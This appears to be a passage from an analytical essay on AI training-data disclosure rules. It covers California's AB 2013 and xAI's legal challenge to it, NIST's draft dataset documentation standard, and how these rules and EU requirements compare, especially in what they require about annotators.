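OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI had already voluntarily listed nearly the same sources in its system card for GPT-5. Popular AI reports that the disclosure also dates the start of data collection to around 2018. This is a small gain, but the date covers so many models that readers can't tell from it when OpenAI collected the data for any one of them.

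OpenAI's "human trainers" write or rate answers for its models, so some of them are annotators. In its disclosure, OpenAI treats them as a source of data, alongside websites and business partners. By mentioning them, it does more than the statute strictly requires, but it does not disclose how many there were or what instructions they followed.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, also names broad groups, among them public internet data and material from third parties. Popular AI considers what an illustrator could learn from such a summary about whether Grok had trained on a particular drawing. At best, the illustrator might find a dataset to search and a period to check. AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

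### Trade secrets and the First Amendment

xAI posted its summary while trying to get the law struck down. It sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. Its complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, describes training datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". If the state forces a company to publish a secret, xAI argues, it takes the company's property without compensation. On appeal, it added that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

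The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, replies in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that much of this material belonged to other people first. It objects to the idea that personal data and copyrighted works become xAI's secrets once xAI has obtained them. This is a fair point about ownership, but it doesn't fully answer xAI, because a company's choice of data can be secret even if all the data is available elsewhere.

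California's better reply is that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret that a high-level summary would reveal. The published disclosures support this, since a competitor would learn almost nothing from the words "public internet data", though a consumer wouldn't learn much either. To sell a new general-purpose model in Europe, a developer must also publish the domains it scraped most, which reveals more to competitors than xAI's broad categories do.

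xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California wants the more lenient test for factual information about products. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal took a middle course. Under the test he considered most suitable, a law must directly advance a substantial government interest without going further than necessary.

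Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He also rejected the argument that the summaries were useless to the public, writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information to evaluate xAI's product (quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026).

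An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is reasonable because the statute introduces its twelve items with the words "including, but not limited to". The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime. California doesn't seem to have penalised anyone yet. Weld (2026), in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*, reports that in March xAI was still complaining that the state hadn't properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law.

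California argues that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from, but LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the statute doesn't require developers to report on bias or on measures against it. *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (MLex, 2026) describes a brief in which researchers supporting the law argue more broadly that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. The summary's seventh item would reveal whether the data includes personal information, but a developer could complete all twelve items without mentioning test questions.

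LawAI also warns that a First Amendment win for xAI could endanger other laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of advanced AI to disclose safety information.

### The burden of finding out

Some information is impractical to disclose even if nobody wants to keep it secret. A stricter Californian bill would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data, and Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often doesn't exist. This is persuasive for scraped text, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes something, no complete register exists, and web pages rarely list the owner of every paragraph and picture.

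AB 2013 largely avoids the problem by requiring developers to state only whether the data include any protected material. The answer is yes for almost any large collection of web pages, so it is easy to give but provides little information.

The objection is also weaker for facts that a developer could have recorded at the time. A developer can write down when a crawl began or what instructions annotators received without a copyright register. These facts become hard to establish only when someone has to reconstruct them years later, as Bandy and Vincent found with BookCorpus. A law that covers systems released since 2022 inevitably requires some reconstruction, but it gives developers of new systems a reason to keep notes.

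### NIST's draft standard

The United States has no federal equivalent of these duties. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a voluntary standard for public documentation of datasets and models. NIST calls the text a "zero draft" because it precedes the formal standards process. It intends to submit the draft to the committee that represents the United States in the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

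NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) proposed a dataset template with six fields: identifying details, intended use, usage rights, composition and provenance, evaluation, and maintenance. It advised organisations to complete all six. The latest version, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026 draft), adds a seventh field, on governance, but only the identifying details are compulsory. Composition and governance are recommended, and the other four fields are optional.

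A document that gave only the 200-tweet dataset's name, version and authors could therefore conform to the basic template. Amironesei and Dunietz also offer a stricter "default profile", which divides the fields into smaller ones. Under this profile, creators must include a short description, say something about composition, and disclose any personal information they know the dataset contains. They must also analyse risks if someone has already publicly traced harm to this dataset or a similar one. This condition is unsuitable for a new kind of dataset, because its creators may be the first people able to notice a danger, before anyone has traced harm to it.

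The profile has a field for annotation, including the guidelines, and one for annotators, where creators describe the annotators' role and how the creators measured agreement between them. Both fields are only recommended, and neither covers pay. Including the guidelines is an improvement on the general datasheet.

The draft is more promising on authorship than either law. Amironesei and Dunietz advise against leaving the work to one person. They want subject-matter experts to describe their own part in making the dataset, and give annotation as an example. On a generous reading, these experts could include the people who did the labelling. In practice, the expert is more likely to be the engineer who organised it, because the person coordinating the document must be a member of staff and many annotators work for a platform or an outsourcing company.

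Trade secrets are much less of a problem here, because Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to omit proprietary information from public documents. An organisation that omits a compulsory field isn't fined, but it can't claim to conform to the standard. Customers could still make conformity a condition of a contract, which might matter more to a small supplier than a distant regulator would.

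Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST describes the next revision as "possibly final". The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, wanted clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST has not met this request. Amironesei and Dunietz leave system documentation to future work because they consider current practice less mature.

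*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) compares NIST's outline with about 1.58 million documentation files for models on Hugging Face. About a third of the 2.3 million models there in December 2025 had no such file. The paper proposes updating the templates regularly to reflect what developers of the most popular models write. This would keep up with new technical terms, but common practice is a poor guide to what is missing. If few developers mention their annotators, a template based on their habits would eventually omit questions about annotators.

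### A voluntary datasheet and a statutory summary

| Instrument | Who answers | Who can read it | Penalty | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary datasheet | Dataset creator | Anyone, if published | None | Who collected the data, and their pay |
| EU Article 10 | Provider of a high-risk system | No separate document; authorities can check | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Annotation as a step in preparing data |
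| EU Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities, on request | Same | Labelling procedures |
| EU public summary | Provider of a general-purpose model | Anyone | Same | No specific heading |
| AB 2013 | Developer of generative AI | Anyone | Probably up to $2,500 per violation | Types of labels |
| NIST draft | Organisation that adopts it | Anyone | None | Role, agreement and guidelines, all recommended |

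None of the six requires a statement from the annotators themselves.

The statutory summaries are stronger on the first three points in that a company can't decline to answer merely because nobody rewards its staff for paperwork. But the company is often only a consumer of the dataset. A developer that trained a chatbot on BookCorpus would have to give the period of collection, which the creators never published. It could ask them, estimate the dates or admit that it doesn't know. The threat of a fine may make the developer search harder, but it won't help if the creators have forgotten the dates.

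The penalty also makes people more cautious about what they write. The general datasheet avoids direct questions about legal compliance, but a lawyer will probably review every sentence written under AB 2013, and the safest sentence is usually the most general one that still complies. A university group with nothing to sell has less reason to be careful.

The voluntary document is better for annotators. The researchers who had the 200 tweets labelled reported the annotators' pay, although no law required it. A developer that trained a chatbot on those tweets could satisfy both the California law and the EU template without reporting that figure.
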